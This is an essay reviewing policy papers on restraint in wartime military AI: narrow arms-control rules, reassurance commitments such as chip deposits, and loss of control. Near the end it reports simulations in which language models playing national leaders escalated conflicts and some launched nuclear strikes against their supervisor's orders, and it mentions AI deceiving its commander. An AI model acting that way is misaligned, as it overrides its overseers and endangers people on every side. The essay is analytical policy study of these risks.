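The easiest commitments to keep in a war are those that require giving up little military advantage. In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, before any army depended on them. Soldiers had other ways to stop an enemy, and the rule still allowed lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs. The American and Chinese statement on human control of nuclear weapons is similarly narrow. Having a person decide whether to use the weapons adds little delay and protects both countries from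 an accident.

The false alarm of September 1983 made the case for a human check clearer. Fujimoto and Benz recount that Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty, judged the warning of American missiles to be false and did not report it as an attack. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches. A system that required officers only to follow procedure would have lost this protection, so a useful rule would require a human to be present and guarantee that person's freedom to doubt the machine.

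Narrow rules do not address most of the danger. The nuclear statement, for example, does not cover autonomous drones, cyberattacks or AI that advises a president on whether to launch. But a narrow rule that survives a war, unlike a broad one that collapses in the first week, could give enemies a reason to trust each other with broader rules later.

### Showing an enemy that its state will survive

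*Demonstrating Restraint* addresses a danger that could arise before a war. A rival might attack the United States first because it fears that the United States will develop AI advanced enough to dictate terms to it indefinitely. Patell and Guest do not assume that such a lead is possible, but they ask how the United States could convince a fearful rival that it would not use AI to destroy the rival as a state. Restraint in this sense allows the United States to build the technology and limits only its use.

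Even an imperfect promise can prevent an attack. Suppose the rival would lose 20 units in a preventive war and 100 if its state were destroyed. It gains from attacking only if it thinks the chance of being destroyed otherwise is above 20 per cent. If it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would obtain it, and an 80 per cent chance that it would be used to destroy the rival's state, the combined risk is 24 per cent. Reassurance that cuts the last figure to 50 per cent lowers the risk to 15 per cent, so the rival no longer gains from attacking.

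It is harder to reassure a rival that is certain the United States will gain the advantage. An aggressive government would make the same promises as a peaceful one and break them later. The table shows illustrative results for an aggressive government that values dominance at 100 units.

| Commitment | Result if the government breaks it | Result if it keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Public promise, with a loss of reputation worth 30 if broken | 70 | 0 |
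| Spending 30 in advance, whatever happens later | 70 | −30 |
| Depositing assets worth 120, forfeited if it breaks the promise | −20 | 0 |

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could back a promise with a deposit by placing AI chips in another country and using them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word. Only the deposit makes keeping the promise worthwhile, and a deposit that looks large today could be trivial to a country that AI had made much richer. A country with overwhelming power might also take the chips back, and a new president could have different aims. Patell and Guest acknowledge that such schemes are far outside normal policy and that the United States would be very unlikely to accept them now.

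More practical measures include consulting Congress before a first strike, giving more of its members access to secret weapons programmes, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI systems should behave. Each would be weak alone, and some could backfire. For example, a sudden change to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons might suggest that the Pentagon had made a breakthrough.

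Even after fighting begins, whether a government perceives an acute threat depends partly on what it thinks its enemy wants. Leaders who believe they would lose a province if defeated have less reason to release an untested AI system than leaders who believe they would lose their country. Limiting war aims could therefore protect safety commitments on both sides, provided the enemy believed they were limited.

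### Whether restraint rewards the aggressor

Many people think a state under attack should not limit the weapons it uses. The aggressor chooses when to start, prepares its weapons in advance and may ignore the rules once fighting begins. A defender that keeps to a limit then loses soldiers and territory to an enemy that never accepted it. The limit may even encourage an attack if potential aggressors expect their victims to fight with fewer weapons. Italy used gas against Ethiopia, which had none, and Ukraine had promised to give up a weapon that Russia kept.

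Fujimoto and Benz mention related, more general criticisms of arms control. Inspections can reveal weaknesses an enemy could exploit, and some scholars think agreements can make war more likely by upsetting a balance of power that had kept the peace. Others consider arms control futile because it does not change the conflicting interests that cause wars. The failure in Geneva supports part of this view, since Russia had attacked its neighbour and was also able to block rules that the neighbour's president had called for.

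Patell and Guest reply that a country can benefit from limiting itself. At times during the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces to keep relations with the Soviet Union stable, even though this made it less able to win a nuclear war. This answer works best before a war, when both sides still have peace to lose. A country that has already been invaded gains much less from reassuring its enemy.

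The International Law Commission's proposed rules are meant to help the victim by letting only the defender suspend a treaty. But both sides in a war usually claim to be defending themselves, and a great power can veto any Security Council decision that it is the aggressor. Both sides would soon use an exception for victims. This is one reason the laws of war bind both sides equally, whoever started the fighting.

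The objection is convincing for a weapon that could save a defender and that the attacker already uses. In the earlier calculation, the expected loss for a state under acute threat was much higher if only its rival adopted the weapon than if both did. Few governments would accept that extra loss to avoid a later danger, and a treaty that relies on their doing so will probably fail. Allies could reduce the extra loss by supplying other weapons to a defender that kept its limits.

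The objection is much weaker against safeguards that protect the defender's own side. Testing whether a drone can recognise friendly soldiers does not reward the aggressor, unless the test takes so long that the front collapses. The same is true of keeping a person in charge of nuclear launch.

### How far advanced AI differs

Fujimoto and Benz draw on an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison to contrast AI with nuclear weapons. Governments developed the bomb, whereas private companies lead in AI. Bombs are physical objects that need large industrial plants, while AI is software. AI also advances so quickly that the technology may have changed before diplomats finish negotiating.

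Restraint would be harder to restore after a war for AI than for chemical weapons, because software is so easy to copy. Inspectors watched the United States destroy its last chemical weapons, but nobody could be sure that a government had deleted every copy of an AI model. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, so it fits on a portable drive. A state could agree to give up an AI system, keep a copy, and bring it back within hours.

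Training the most powerful AI systems, or running thousands of copies of them, requires large data centres that use a lot of electricity. Satellite images and power records can help reveal these centres, so limits on training or large-scale use are easier to check than limits on possession. But limits on training or large-scale use would not help against small models already installed in drones.

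Advanced AI may also endanger its own user, as a landmine can, but it could do so by deceiving its commander. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulations in which five language models acted as national leaders and all escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly. In a later study of twelve models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. These were games played by models that are now old, so the results don't reliably predict how often current systems would do the same in a real crisis.

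*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably reach them. By this definition, people can lose control because of AI that is far from superhuman, even if the AI never gains control itself. For example, an army could lose control of a battle if its software misreported the enemy's movements.

When an AI system endangers the side using it, that side has a selfish reason for caution, like the one that led Soviet officers to reject automatic launch. This motive should work best against sudden failures that leaders expect to hit their own forces. It offers little protection against what Fujimoto and Benz call gradual disempowerment, in which armies replace people with faster machines one task at a time until nobody can effectively supervise the machines. Each replacement helps in the current war, and the loss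 of control comes later. Leaders may also believe that only the enemy's AI is unsafe.

Even enemies could benefit from each other's safeguards. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that countries may want their adversaries to keep humans in charge, because an autonomous system without human compassion could be worse than a hostile officer. There is a precedent from 1962, when an American defence official publicly described the locks on nuclear weapons, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt them. Sharing methods for controlling AI would be riskier, because a more reliable system is also a more useful weapon. Governments could start by sharing safeguards that, like the locks, make a weapon safer without making it more powerful, such as secure authorisation and shutdown controls.
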